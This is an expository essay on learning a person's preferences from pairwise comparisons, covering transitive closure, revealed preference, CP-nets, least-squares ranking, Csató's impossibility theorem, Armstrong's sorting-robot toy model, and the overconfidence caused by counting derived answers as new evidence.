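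The derived comparisons soon outnumber the recorded ones. A single chain of ten outcomes needs only nine recorded comparisons, but its closure ranks all 45 pairs, including 36 that nobody compared directly. A computer can find these quickly. A standard method takes each outcome in turn as a possible intermediate step and checks, for every pair, whether a path connects the two through it. This takes about a thousand checks for ten outcomes.

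The closure also shows whether the record contains a circle. If it contains A over B, B over C and C over A, the closure puts A above itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls strict preferences acyclic if they contain no such circle, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. Someone who prefers A to B and B to C, but has no view about A and C, has acyclic preferences that are not transitive. A learner can therefore check Ruth's answers for circles without assuming that she holds every preference that follows from them.

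### What purchases reveal

Economists apply the same reasoning to what people buy. Demuynck and Hjertstrand (2019), in *Samuelson's Approach to Revealed Preference Theory*, describe how this reasoning developed. If a shopper buys one bundle of goods when she could have afforded another, the purchase directly reveals that she prefers the one she bought. A chain of such purchases linking two bundles indirectly reveals a preference between them.

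Suppose a shopper has £3 to spend each day and buys one bag of fruit:

| Day | Apples | Bananas | Peaches | She buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | £3 | £2 | £4 | Apples |
| Tuesday | £4 | £3 | £2 | Bananas |
| Wednesday | £4 | £4 | £3 | Peaches |

On Monday she bought apples when she could have bought bananas for less, so she directly revealed that she prefers apples to bananas. She could not afford a bag of peaches, so her choice doesn't show how she ranks them. On Tuesday she revealed that she prefers bananas to peaches. On Wednesday she could afford only the peaches. She never bought either apples or peaches when she could have bought the other, but her purchases on Monday and Tuesday indirectly reveal that she prefers apples to peaches.

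Samuelson's weak axiom of revealed preference, also from 1938, forbids directly conflicting preferences between two bundles. If a purchase reveals that the shopper prefers apples to bananas, no other purchase may reveal that she prefers bananas to apples. In 1950 Hendrik Houthakker extended this to chains of preferences with his strong axiom, which forbids circles of any length.

If Wednesday's prices are instead £2 for apples, £4 for bananas and £3 for peaches, and she still buys peaches, she directly reveals that she prefers peaches to apples. No two of her purchases conflict, so she satisfies the weak axiom. But together they put apples above bananas, bananas above peaches and peaches above apples, which violates the strong axiom.

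Samuelson and Houthakker assumed that an economist could observe what a shopper would buy at every possible combination of prices. In practice, economists have only a finite list of purchases. In 1967 Sydney Afriat showed when some utility function can explain such a list, meaning that the shopper always bought something at least as good as anything else she could afford. The function must always rank some slightly different bundle above the one she has, which rules out the empty explanation that she likes everything equally. Such a function exists exactly when the purchases satisfy a slightly relaxed version of Houthakker's axiom. Under this version, if purchases reveal, directly or through a chain, that she prefers x to y, she must never buy y when x would have cost less.

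One direction is easy to check with the fruit example. In the original week, apples must have higher utility than bananas, and bananas higher utility than peaches, so utilities of 3, 2 and 1 work. In the changed week, peaches must also have higher utility than apples, and no three numbers can satisfy all three conditions. It is harder to prove that whenever the purchases pass the test, the numbers extend to a utility function over every possible basket, including mixtures she has never bought. Afriat's theorem also guarantees a function that is continuous, never falls as quantities increase, and is concave, which roughly means that extra fruit brings diminishing returns. So if any utility function explains the purchases, one with these properties does too, and no finite list of purchases at fixed prices could show that a shopper's utility lacks them.

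Checking chains doesn't always provide an additional test. In *Transitivity of preferences*, Cherchye, Demuynck and De Rock examine when purchases can break the strong axiom without also breaking the weak one. With only two goods they never can, as Hugh Rose proved in 1958. With more goods, it depends on the prices and on how much the shopper spends. The condition uses scaled prices, which are each day's prices divided by what she spent that day. Checking chains adds nothing if, in every set of three days, one day's scaled prices are all at least as high as, or all no higher than, some weighted average of the other two days' scaled prices. If any set of three fails this condition, the shopper could buy bundles that reveal a cycle of preferences without any direct conflict between two purchases.

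In the original week, Wednesday's prices (£4, £4 and £3) are all at least as high as Tuesday's (£4, £3 and £2). Since the shopper spends the same amount every day, no purchases at these prices could have formed a circle without two of them conflicting directly. The changed week fails the condition, so its circle was possible. An economist can work this out from prices and budgets before seeing what anyone buys. The economist can still infer from the purchases in the original week that she prefers apples to peaches, so a chain can give a new conclusion without further testing her consistency.

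The economist does the chaining, and the shopper may never have thought about apples and peaches together. If she hasn't, "apples over peaches" is neither a simple nor a composite preference of hers, because Armstrong defines both by what happens in the person's mind.

### Other things equal

Comparisons come from conversation as well as from prices. People often state preferences as general rules and leave it understood that other things are equal, or *ceteris paribus*. *CP-nets* (Boutilier, Brafman and colleagues, 2004) quotes the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson telling his wife that a round table is better than a square one. He meant only that it is better than a square one of similar height, wood and price. Armstrong's foreground definition has the same form, and he noted the resemblance between CP-nets and his maps.

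A CP-net, short for conditional preference network, stores such rules. For each variable, the person says which other variables affect her preference about it. Those variables are called its parents. She then ranks the variable's values for each combination of its parents' values. One of the examples by Boutilier and colleagues is a dinner with a main course, a soup and a wine. It takes five rules:

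- Meat is better than fish as a main course.
- With meat, fish soup is better than vegetable soup.
- With fish as the main course, vegetable soup is better, because two fish courses are too many.
- With fish soup, white wine is better than red.
- With vegetable soup, red wine is better than white.

To compare two dinners, the learner looks for a sequence of single changes that leads from one to the other, where each change is an improvement according to some rule. Start with meat, vegetable soup and white wine. Changing the wine to red is an improvement, because red goes better with vegetable soup. Changing the soup to fish is another improvement, because fish soup goes better with meat. So meat, fish soup and red wine is better than the dinner at the start, although no rule compares the two directly and the final pairing of fish soup with red wine is not what the diner would choose. Working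 through all eight dinners gives this order:

| Place | Main course | Soup | Wine |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Meat | Fish | White |
| 2 | Meat | Fish | Red |
| 3 | Meat | Vegetable | Red |
| 4 or 5 | Meat | Vegetable | White |
| 4 or 5 | Fish | Vegetable | Red |
| 6 | Fish | Vegetable | White |
| 7 | Fish | Fish | White |
| 8 | Fish | Fish | Red |

Eight dinners make 28 pairs. In 12 of these, the dinners differ in only one course, so a rule ranks them directly. Chains of one-course changes rank another 15. The last pair, the two dinners that share fourth and fifth place, remains unranked.

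No sequence of improvements connects those two. The diner can improve the dinner with fish as the main course by switching to meat. But she would then have to change the red wine to white while keeping the vegetable soup, which makes the dinner worse. Switching temporarily to fish soup doesn't help, because she would have to change back to vegetable soup at the end, which is also worse when the main course is meat. In the other direction, she would have to switch from meat to fish at some point, which is never an improvement.

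The meat dinner breaks the rules about soup and wine, and the fish dinner breaks only the rule about the main course. The net doesn't determine whether two small faults are worse than one large one. For nets without loops, Boutilier and colleagues proved that a sequence of improvements leads from one dinner to another exactly when the second is better in every ranking that fits the rules. So when there is no sequence in either direction, the rules leave open which dinner is better.

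The diner herself may still have a view. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes three kinds of gap in a person's preferences: those she could fill in only one way, perhaps by thinking a little longer, those she could fill in several ways, and those she cannot fill at all. For instance, she might be unable to say whether it would be worse to lose the pyramids of Giza or the giant panda. A net does not distinguish between these gaps and leaves the comparison blank in each case.

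Leaving some pairs unranked can be useful. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules* (2022) uses a small net to describe a man's judgements about cutting in line, which depend on whether he is at an airport and whether he is on time. The resulting order has two parts with no ranking between them, so the model can keep different scenarios separate. Armstrong's preorder method would centre both parts on zero.

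The net also implies preferences that the diner may not have noticed. Suppose she had stated only the two wine rules and a preference for fish soup over vegetable soup. Fish soup with the wrong wine then ranks above vegetable soup with the right one, because the soup rule applies whatever the wine. Boutilier and colleagues call it somewhat surprising that a parent variable automatically takes priority like this. If the diner was picturing white wine when she said she preferred fish soup, she might not agree. Armstrong's normal range would let a learner limit the rule to the wines she had in mind, but a CP-net applies it to every wine. Even the 12 "direct" comparisons between dinners therefore depend on five generalisations, and she may never have pictured most of the dinners.

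### When the rules form a loop

In the dinner net, the main course affects the soup and the soup affects the wine, with no loop back. Boutilier and colleagues proved that every net without a loop is consistent, meaning at least one ranking fits all its rules. They also found it hard to think of natural preferences that needed loops.

*The Computational Complexity of Dominance and Consistency in CP-Nets* (Goldsmith, Lang and colleagues, 2014) gives a simple example of a loop, in which each of two choices depends on the other. A diner prefers meat if the wine is red and fish if it is white, and also prefers red wine with meat and white with fish. These rules are consistent, and both matching dinners beat both mismatched ones. No net without a loop gives the same comparisons. Boutilier and colleagues suggest merging such variables, so that "meat with red" becomes one value of a single variable.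 This would work for a dinner, but the diner would have to rank whole combinations, which gives up some of the brevity that makes nets attractive.

Other loops have no consistent ranking. For example, someone might want her scarf to match her coat, but her coat to contrast with her scarf. If she starts in a dark coat and a dark scarf, she improves her outfit by changing to a light coat, then to a light scarf, then back to the dark coat, and then back to the dark scarf. After these four improvements, she is wearing what she started with. Each rule looks sensible by itself, and a learner can discover that they conflict only by chaining them.

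How hard it is to chain the rules depends on the shape of the net. In a net without loops, finding the best outcome is easy. The diner picks her favourite main course, then the best soup to go with it, then the best wine to go with the soup. Comparing two given outcomes can be much harder. For variables with two values each, Boutilier and colleagues showed that when there are no loops and each variable has at most one parent, the work grows only with the square of the number of variables. If variables can have several parents, the problem can be NP-complete, even when no two variables are linked by more than one route, which means no known method solves every case in time bounded by a fixed power of the problem's size.

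For nets in general, Goldsmith and colleagues proved that comparing two outcomes is PSPACE-complete, and so is checking whether the rules are consistent. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but perhaps an enormous amount of time. It includes everything in NP and is probably larger. These two problems are hard because a sequence of improvements can be very long and can change the same variable back and forth. Finding one is a planning problem, in which each rule is a possible action. Eight dinners are few enough to compare easily, but 30 variables with two values each give more than a billion outcomes, and Armstrong wants a utility function over whole worlds.

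### An order without strengths

Chains of comparisons produce only an order, however long they are. Pigozzi, Tsoukiàs and Viappiani (2014), in *Preferences in Artificial Intelligence*, explain that if a set of numbers represents an order, any other set that keeps the order represents it equally well. The shopper's purchases fit utilities of 100, 2 and 1 for apples, bananas and peaches just as well as 3, 2 and 1.

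The evenly spaced utilities in Armstrong's chains are therefore a convention. His map would give Ruth's two preferences the same weight even if her real utilities were the 5, 4 and 1 of the earlier example. The weights also depend on which other holidays are in the chain. Adding a week at a lake between the mountains and home shrinks the gap between the sea and the mountains from ½ to ⅓, although Ruth feels no differently about either.

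A learner who wants to know how strong preferences are has to ask for more information. Pigozzi and colleagues describe comparisons of differences, such as whether Ruth prefers the sea to the mountains by more than she prefers the mountains to home. Questions about trade-offs can also help. If Ruth prefers the sea to the mountains and a cheap week to an expensive one, other things equal, the learner can't work out by chaining whether she would rather have an expensive week by the sea or a cheap one in the mountains. Her answer would show whether the sea is worth the extra money to her.

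Chaining also doesn't show that Ruth would make the comparison herself. A net implies that one dinner is better than another when every transitive ranking that fits its rules puts them in that order. The conclusion applies to Ruth only if she has such a ranking, and she may not. A learner that stores only the comparisons she has made, and derives the rest when it needs them, can still tell which of her answers would give it new information.

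## Combining comparisons into one utility scale

Once a learner has recorded a person's direct comparisons, it still has to turn them into one set of utilities. Armstrong's first method gave each partial preference a small utility function of its own and added these functions together. In *Toy model piece #5* he explained why this fails, using five comparisons that all have weight 1:

- A over B
- B over C
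- A over C
- B over D
- B over E

### Adding up wins and losses

The small utility function for "A over B" gives A half a point, takes half a point from B and leaves everything else at zero. Adding the five functions therefore amounts to counting wins and losses:

| Outcome | Wins | Losses | Utility | Utility if the person also prefers B to F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1½ |
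| C | 0 | 2 | −1 | −1 |
| D | 0 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| E | 0 | 1 | −½ | −½ |
| F | | | | −½ |

A and B get equal utility, even though the person compared them directly and preferred A. A sixth comparison, B over F, puts B above A. But F may be something the person would rank below almost anything. B gains only because the record includes a comparison of F with B and none of F with A.

Asking about the missing pairs helps only if the person has simple preferences about them. If the person compares A with D and with E, and prefers A both times, A rises to 2 while B stays at 1. If the person has never weighed A against D, and can only reason that A is better than B and B is better than D, the answer is composite. Armstrong's method does not record it as a partial preference, so A stays where it was.

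A learner could count composite answers anyway. If it counted everything in the transitive closure, and the record had no circles, the order would be correct, because A would beat B and everything that B beats. But the gaps in utility would depend on how many outcomes the learner had asked about. In the five-comparison example, A would get 2, B would get 1, and the others would get −1 each, which puts B 2 points above C. Adding F would put B 2½ points above C, although the person has said nothing new about either. The learner would also be treating derived answers as new evidence.

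Armstrong also objects to how the method sets the gap between A and C. Given only A over B and B over C, it puts A 1 point above C. Adding A over C widens the gap to 2, although the first two comparisons already implied that A was better. Armstrong thinks that a direct comparison of weight 1 should never push two outcomes more than 1 apart, and should pull them together if they are already further apart, because a weight of 1 means that the person does not prefer A to C very strongly.

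### Fitting distances

His replacement treats each weight as a target distance. If the record contains only one comparison between two outcomes and nothing else about either, their utilities differ by exactly its weight. When several comparisons can't all meet their targets, the learner chooses the utilities that miss by the least in total squared error. Armstrong calls this total the energy. Writing A for the utility of A, and so on, the learner minimises

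(A − B − 1)² + (B − C − 1)² + (A − C − 1)² + (B − D − 1)² + (B − E − 1)².

Only differences matter, so B can be set to 0. D and E each appear in one term, and setting both to −1 makes those terms vanish. That leaves

(A − 1)² + (−C − 1)² + (A − C − 1)².

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to A and C are both zero, which gives 2A − C = 2 and 2C − A = −2. Adding these equations gives A + C = 0, so C = −A and 3A = 2. The solution is

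A = 2/3, B = 0, C = −2/3, D = E = −1.

A is now above B. If the learner adds B over F, F gets −1 and no other utility changes.

A and C end up 4/3 apart, a compromise between the gap of 2 implied by the chain through B and the gap of 1 given by the direct comparison. The result is closer to 1 because the chain's adjustment is spread over two comparisons. Each step in the chain shrinks from 1 to 2/3, and the direct gap grows from 1 to 4/3, so all three comparisons are off by 1/3. This compromise makes sense only if the person judged A against C directly, rather than working out the answer through B.

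The two methods also rank C and D differently, though the person never compared them and no chain of preferences ranks them. Counting wins puts C below D, since C lost twice and D once, while least squares puts C a third of a point above D. Both are below B, but the person prefers A to C by only 1 point, which suggests that C is slightly higher than its comparison with B alone would put it.

Armstrong's full formula allows for unequal weights, and for preferences that rank many worlds at once. Let wᵢ be the weight of preference i, Uᵢ its own small utility function, and U the utility function that the learner is looking for. For every pair in which preference i ranks H above G, the squared error is

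(wᵢ(Uᵢ(H) − Uᵢ(G)) − (U(H) − U(G)))².

The learner averages this over all the pairs that the preference ranks, so that "more smiles are better" doesn't outweigh a single comparison just because it covers more worlds. It then multiplies each average by wᵢ and adds the results, so the weight enters twice, once as strength and once as importance.

Suppose Ruth has two conflicting preferences, one for the sea over the mountains with weight 3 and another for the mountains over the sea with weight 1. If d is how far the sea ends up above the mountains on the utility scale, the learner minimises 3(d − 3)² + (d + 1)², which gives d = 2. Without multiplying the squared terms by their weights, d would be 1, halfway between 3 and −1, so the multiplication moves the result towards the stronger preference.

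### The comparison graph

Psychologists and sports statisticians were using least squares on comparisons long before Armstrong. Csató (2018), in *An impossibility theorem for paired comparisons*, traces the method to Thurstone in 1927 and Horst in 1932. Leake used it in 1976 to rank football teams, as Hirani, Kalyanaraman and Watts (2010), in *Least Squares Ranking on Graphs*, recount. This literature draws a comparison graph, with a point for each outcome and a line for each recorded comparison, and solves one equation per point. When every comparison has weight 1, the equation for an outcome X is

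(number of comparisons of X) × U(X) − (total utility of the outcomes compared with X) = wins − losses.

In Armstrong's example, the equations for A and B are

2A − B − C = 2 and 4B − A − C − D − E = 2.

Their right-hand sides are equal, which is the same tie that counting wins produced. The left-hand sides break the tie by including the utilities of the outcomes each one was compared with. The first equation can also be written A = ½((B + 1) + (C + 1)), so A's utility is the average of the values suggested by its two comparisons. Here B + 1 is 1 and C + 1 is 1/3, so A is 2/3.

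Csató (2018), in *A graph interpretation of the least squares ranking method*, proves that a learner can usually reach the solution by starting from wins minus losses and correcting in rounds. The first correction looks at outcomes one line away in the graph, the next at outcomes two lines away, and so on. B has the most comparisons, four, so every score is divided by 4, and A and B both start at 2/4 = ½. The outcomes compared with B have scores of 2, −2, −1 and −1, which average −½. A has only two comparisons, with scores of 2 and −2, and its own score of 2 fills the two empty places, for an average of 1. The learner divides these averages by 4 again and adds them on:

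| | A | B | C | D and E |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.50 | −0.25 |
| After one correction | 0.75 | 0.38 | −0.50 | −0.31 |
| Limit | 1.07 | 0.40 | −0.27 | −0.60 |

The limit is Armstrong's solution with every utility raised by 0.4, because this version makes the utilities add up to zero. One correction is enough to separate A from B, but other orderings can take much longer to settle. In Csató's seven-object example, three objects have the same number of wins minus losses but finish at 1.81, 0.48 and −0.19. The first beat an object that had beaten the third. The final order of all seven emerges only after the thirteenth correction, and Csató concedes that it is not clear why such long paths should still matter. The same doubt applies to a person's values, since it is hard to say why Ruth's view of two holidays she has no interest in, several comparisons away, should change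 the sea's utility relative to home's.

The fit also leaves errors, which are worth keeping. Hirani and colleagues call comparisons consistent when the signed differences around every loop of the graph add up to zero. Going from A to B to C and back to A gives 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, so the person in Armstrong's example is inconsistent, even though their preferences are transitive. If they preferred C to A instead, the loop would add up to 3, and least squares would give A, B and C the same utility, as it would for someone indifferent between all three. The fits for these two people would differ only in their errors, which are zero for the indifferent person and one point on each comparison for the person with circular preferences.

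### Outcomes that nothing links

Armstrong calls two outcomes linked if a preference ranks them directly or if a series of rankings connects them, whichever way each ranking points. C and D are linked because both were compared with B, even though no chain of preferences ranks one above the other. Once the learner fixes the utility of one outcome in a linked class, least squares has exactly one solution for that class. In Csató's graph terms, the solution is unique if and only if the comparison graph is connected.

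The comparisons don't determine how utilities in one linked class relate to those in another. Suppose the person has only two preferences, A over C and B over D. A is then 1 above C and B is 1 above D, but moving B and D up or down together by any amount doesn't change the error. Armstrong fixes this by giving every class the same average utility. A and B then get ½, C and D get −½, and E, which isn't compared with anything, gets 0.

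When a reader asked about the intuition for equal averages, Armstrong replied that the learner has no information to distinguish the classes, and that if it later adds a utility function that does, that function alone will determine the average gap between them. This is a reasonable argument for a placeholder. But the placeholder, like Armstrong's centred preorders, ranks outcomes that the person never compared, and the ranking depends on what else is in each class. If the person adds a preference for D over F, the second class becomes B, D and F, with utilities of 1, 0 and −1. B is now half a point above A, though the new preference concerns only D and F.

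Others who use the method are more reluctant to compare unlinked groups. Hirani and colleagues treat each group as a separate ranking problem, and Csató writes that "it seems strange to rank them on the same scale". In his paper on impossibility, Csató mentions a convention equivalent to Armstrong's, which sets each group's total to zero, but warns that such rankings may be controversial. A sports statistician can publish two league tables, but Armstrong wants a single utility function over all worlds, so he needs either the convention or a preference that connects the groups. One such preference is enough here. If the person prefers D to A with weight 1, the order is B, D, A, C, with a step of 1 between neighbours.

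### An average over all the chains

Least squares has another description, which shows how much of the work chains are doing. A spanning tree is a smallest possible set of comparisons that still connects every outcome. It has no loops, so its comparisons can't conflict, and there is only one way to get from any outcome to any other. Once B is set to 0, each tree therefore determines every utility exactly. Armstrong's graph has three spanning trees, because the only loop is the triangle of A, B and C, and the learner can break it by leaving out any one side:

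| Comparison left out | A | B | C | D and E | Gap between A and C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over C | 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 2 |
| A over B | 0 | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| B over C | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Average | 2/3 | 0 | −2/3 | −1 | 4/3 |

The averages are the least-squares utilities for every connected comparison graph, as Bozóki and Tsyganok (2017) proved in *The (logarithmic) least squares optimality of the arithmetic (geometric) mean*. Lundy, Siraj and Greco had already proved this for graphs in which every pair has been compared, where a simple formula gives the least-squares solution. No such formula exists when comparisons are missing, so Bozóki and Tsyganok needed a different proof.

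They pair up the trees. In the tree that leaves out A over C, the learner derives the gap from A to C by going through B, and gets 1 + 1 = 2. Restoring A over C and removing A over B, the first step of that route, gives the other tree in the pair. There the learner derives the gap from A to B by going through C, and gets 1 − 1 = 0. The two derived gaps add up to 2, as do the two recorded gaps they replace. The sums match in every such pair. So across all the trees, the derived gaps at each outcome add up to the recorded gaps they replace, and the average of the trees satisfies the least-squares equations.

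The theorem shows that a least-squares fit already includes what every chain of comparisons in the record implies, so a learner doesn't need to ask Ruth for her composite answers in order to use them. Least squares is also the practical way to calculate the fit. With ten outcomes and every pair compared, it needs only ten linear equations, while there are 10⁸ spanning trees.

Bozóki and Tsyganok also give the method a physical form, which makes Armstrong's word "energy" quite apt. Replace each comparison with a battery and a resistor, where the battery's voltage is the recorded difference and all the resistors are equal. The voltages at the points then settle where the circuit uses the least power, and these are the least-squares utilities. In Armstrong's triangle, the direct line from A to C has one resistor, and the route through B has two in a row, so it pulls half as hard. The gap is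 therefore a weighted average of the direct value, 1, and the chained value, 2:

(1 × 1 + ½ × 2) / (1 + ½) = 4/3.

A chain of three comparisons counts a third as much as a direct one, and so on. This weighting seems sensible if each comparison has some error of its own, since errors build up along a chain.

But several chains can outvote a direct comparison. Suppose a person prefers A to B, and there are four further pairs of outcomes, P₁ and Q₁ up to P₄ and Q₄. In each pair the person prefers B to P, P to Q, and A to Q. All weights are 1. These preferences are perfectly transitive, with A at the top and B second. But each pair also suggests that B is 2 points above Q and A only 1 point above it, which would put A 1 point below B. There are four such chains, each counting a third as much as the direct comparison, so the gap from A down to B is

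(1 × 1 + 4 × ⅓ × (−1)) / (1 + 4 × ⅓) = −1/7.

Least squares ranks B above A, even though A has five wins and no losses and B has four wins and one loss. Armstrong rejected his first method partly because it could make this kind of error, but in this case it correctly ranks A above B.

Whether the result is a mistake depends on where the weights came from. If the person really prefers A to Q exactly as strongly as B to P, then the strengths of their preferences conflict, and A over B is the one that doesn't fit the others. But if the learner only heard "A over Q" and assigned it a weight of 1 by default, the conflict comes from the default weights. Least squares needs measured strengths, and people may not be good at supplying them. A reader of *Full toy model for preference learning* pointed out that people have trouble using a consistent scale when values differ by several orders of magnitude,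 and don't realize it. The reader would want a model of people that could learn about such errors from evidence other than answers to questions.

Bozóki and Tsyganok's proof covers equally weighted comparisons. They suggest extending it to weighted errors, which Armstrong's formula uses, but do not do so.

### What remote comparisons can change

One might hope for a method that gives indirect comparisons their due, but doesn't let a comparison between two outcomes disturb the order of two others. Csató proved that there is none, if "their due" means the second of these conditions:

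- **Independence of irrelevant matches:** the order of two outcomes does not depend on comparisons that involve neither of them.
- **Self-consistency:** if one outcome does at least as well as another against outcomes that rank at least as high, it ranks at least as high itself. If it does better somewhere, or faces something that ranks higher, it ranks strictly higher.

The method's own ranking decides which outcomes rank higher, hence the name of the second condition.

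Four outcomes are enough for the proof. Suppose Ruth likes a lake and a forest equally, a forest and a city equally, and a desert and a lake equally, but prefers the desert to the city. She has not compared the lake with the city or the forest with the desert. Self-consistency then has these consequences:

1. The lake and the city were both compared with the forest and the desert. The lake tied with both, and the city lost to the desert, so the lake ranks above the city.
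2. The desert and the forest were both compared with the lake and the city. The desert beat the city, and the forest only tied with it, so the desert ranks above the forest.
3. Suppose the forest ranked at least as high as the lake. Then the desert would rank above the city. The lake and the forest tied in all their comparisons, but the lake would have tied with higher-ranking outcomes (the forest and the desert, against the lake and the city). So the lake would rank above the forest, which contradicts the supposition.

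The lake must therefore rank above the forest. If Ruth changes one answer and prefers the city to the desert, the same argument with the roles exchanged shows that the forest must rank above the lake. Her changed answer involved neither the lake nor the forest, so a self-consistent method has to violate independence.

Least squares is self-consistent, and puts the desert at 3/8, the lake at 1/8, the forest at −1/8 and the city at −3/8. Counting wins is independent but not self-consistent, and gives the lake and the forest equal scores. Csató considers self-consistency the harder of the two conditions to dispute, and the example partly supports this. Ruth's three ties would imply that she likes the desert and the city equally, which she doesn't. At least one tie must therefore hide a small difference, like the differences between neighbouring coffee cups, and least squares spreads the discrepancy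 evenly over all four answers. Someone who thinks that Ruth's preferences have an order but no distances has less reason to accept this, because she said she liked the lake and the forest equally and, on that view, her opinion of deserts and cities is no reason to overrule her.

Self-consistency restricts only outcomes with the same number of comparisons, so it doesn't settle the order of A and B in Armstrong's example, where B has twice as many. Independence wouldn't have prevented the addition of F from counting against A either, because the comparison of B over F involves B.

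The conflict disappears if the learner compares every pair equally often, because least squares and counting wins then produce the same ranking and both conditions hold. This is practical for a sports league, but less so for a person's values, because there are far too many pairs and the person may have no simple preference about many of them. If Ruth answers the missing questions by chaining other comparisons, the graph will look complete without containing a simple preference for every pair.

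Least squares does satisfy a weaker form of independence. Suppose that, for each outcome outside a group, every member of the group has been compared with it the same number of times. Csató shows that comparisons among the outside outcomes then never change the order within the group, and comparisons within the group never change the order of the outside outcomes. In Armstrong's example, D and E form such a group because each was compared once with B and with nothing else. They stay tied whatever the person later says about how A, B and C compare. If the order of a few outcomes matters, a learner can therefore protect it to some degree by asking the same questions about each of them.

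### The sorting robot

Armstrong tried out the whole procedure on an imaginary robot in *Full toy model for preference learning*. The robot works in a room with four bins and a conveyor belt, which brings in bleggs (blue eggs) and rubes (red cubes) and carries them out again on the right if nobody picks them up. Armstrong imagines that somebody trained it sloppily, and left it with several overlapping models of its job. About a single rube, it has four simple preferences:

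- in the rube bin over in the blegg bin
- in the rube bin over on the floor
- on the floor over in the blegg bin
- on the floor over on the belt

The robot also thinks that any object on the belt is worse off one step further to the right. Its answers vary with the phrasing of the question, so each preference has an average weight and a standard deviation. Armstrong gave it almost no other simple preferences about rubes. When someone asks it to compare a rube in the rube bin with one on the belt, it compares the bin with the floor and the floor with the belt, then combines the results.

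The two bins and the floor form a triangle like A, B and C, with a direct comparison between the bins and a chain through the floor. As in that example, the fitted values fall between those implied by the direct comparison and those implied by the comparisons with the floor. The belt is linked to the floor by a single preference, much as D is linked to B, so a rube on the belt is valued below a rube on the floor on average.

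The method goes wrong with bleggs. The robot has the same preferences about them with the bins exchanged, but cares less, so Armstrong lowers each weight. Its preference for the floor over the belt was already weak, and this reduces it to zero. No preference then connects a blegg on the belt with a blegg anywhere else, so the belt becomes its own linked class, and the method gives it an average of zero.

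Suppose the belt has four places and each step to the right lowers an object's score by 1 point. From left to right, the places get 1½, ½, −½ and −1½, while the floor gets 0. Armstrong remarks that, by common sense, the places should start at 0 and go down from there. The scores imply that the robot would rather leave a blegg at the start of the belt than on the floor, though it has no such preference. This error seldom affects what the robot does, because it can lift objects off the belt at any time before they leave the room. But it would matter at the end of the run, when any object still on the belt stays there.

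Armstrong removes the odd values by giving the robot, in advance, a meta-preference that only preferences involving the bins should matter. Its weight is small compared with the range of utilities on the belt, but it acts on the weights of the underlying preferences, and the two preferences that concern only the floor and the belt have even smaller weights. Those two weights drop to zero, and the belt disappears from the utility function. A second meta-preference, that the robot should treat rubes and bleggs symmetrically, moves their weights closer together. A third would reduce each weight by its standard deviation, so that a preference counts for less if it changes with the wording of the question.

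Deleting the unlinked class works here because the belt hardly matters to the robot. If the class contained something important, the learner would need the missing comparison instead. Asking the robot to compare a blegg in its bin with one on the belt would not supply it, because the robot would try to compare the bin with the floor and then the floor with the belt, and it has no preference for the second step.

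## What goes wrong when a derived answer is counted as new evidence

A learner that fits utilities by least squares can also estimate how far off they are likely to be. Singh, Iliopoulos and Davidov (2024) prove in *Least squares for cardinal paired comparisons data* that an extra comparison never makes this uncertainty larger. Their proof assumes that the errors in the answers are independent and have the same typical size. Composite answers inherit errors from the comparisons they are derived from, so their errors may be neither independent nor of the same typical size.

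### Three ways to reach the same answer

Armstrong doesn't calculate how much this matters, but Ruth's three holidays are enough to do it. Call the sea A, the mountains B and home D. The learner wants to know two gaps in utility, x = U(A) − U(B) and z = U(B) − U(D). Ruth reports y₁ for x, y₂ for z, and y₃ for the whole gap from A to D, which is x + z. Suppose that y₁ and y₂ have independent errors that average zero and have a variance (average squared error) of 1. If the learner assumes the same about y₃, it minimises

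(y₁ − x)² + (y₂ − z)² + (y₃ − x − z)²,

which gives

x = (2y₁ − y₂ + y₃)/3.

The formula combines two estimates of x, y₁ and y₃ − y₂. The second counts half as much because it contains two errors. If the three errors really are independent, the variance of the result is (4 + 1 + 1)/9 = 2/3, compared with 1 without y₃. The learner also calculates a variance of 2/3 for the gap from A to D, compared with 2 without y₃.

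Suppose Ruth got y₃ by adding y₁ and y₂. Substituting y₁ + y₂ for y₃ in the formula gives x = y₁, the same estimate the learner had before she answered. Its variance is still 1, but the learner calculates it as 2/3. For the gap from A to D, the true variance is 2, three times what the learner calculates. If the errors are normally distributed, the learner's 95% interval for this gap will contain the true value only about 74% of the time.

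Ruth might instead remember how she reached her answer but not the numbers. She judges the sea against the mountains again, then the mountains against home, and adds the results. Each judgment has a fresh error, so y₃ has a variance of 2. This gives the learner some new information about x, but y₃ − y₂ now has a variance of 3 and should count only a third as much as y₁. The best attainable variance is 1/(1 + 1/3) = 3/4.

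If Ruth pictured a week by the sea and a week at home and compared them directly, with an independent error of variance 1, the learner's figure of 2/3 is right. The learner claims 2/3 in every row of this table:

| How Ruth reached y₃ | A to B: variance of the learner's estimate | A to B: best attainable | A to D: variance of the learner's estimate | A to D: best attainable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
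| Added up y₁ and y₂ | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Judged both steps again | 7/9 | 3/4 | 10/9 | 1 |
| Compared A with D directly | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

An extra answer can even make the estimates worse. If Ruth went from the sea to home through four other holidays and made a new judgment at each of the five steps, y₃ would have a variance of 5. Counting it as an ordinary comparison would raise the variance of x from 1 to 10/9.

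Repetition makes the overconfidence worse. If Ruth gives her added-up answer ten times and the learner counts each one as new evidence, it will calculate a variance below 0.1 for the gap from A to D, when the true variance is still 2.

An added-up answer also makes Ruth look more reliable than she is. Singh and colleagues estimate the error variance from the squared errors that remain after the fit. Those errors are zero here because y₃ matches the other two answers exactly, so a learner with only these three answers would conclude that Ruth makes no errors.

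Medical statisticians know this problem from trials that compare several treatments. Higgins, Jackson and colleagues (2012), in *Consistency and inconsistency in network meta-analysis*, note that when a single trial compares three treatments, any two of the differences between them determine the third, so their agreement is no evidence that the trial is right. Senn (2009), in *Overstating the evidence*, considers double counting a more serious problem for reviews of medical evidence than missing studies, though it has received less attention.

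### Recording only which outcome won

Suppose Ruth now says only which outcome she prefers, not how strongly, and the learner gives every answer a weight of 1. Her first two answers put the sea 2 points above home. She then infers from them that she prefers the sea to home, and the learner records this with a weight of 1 as well. The formula now gives x = (2 − 1 + 1)/3 = 2/3, and z is also 2/3, so the gap between the sea and home shrinks from 2 to 4/3.

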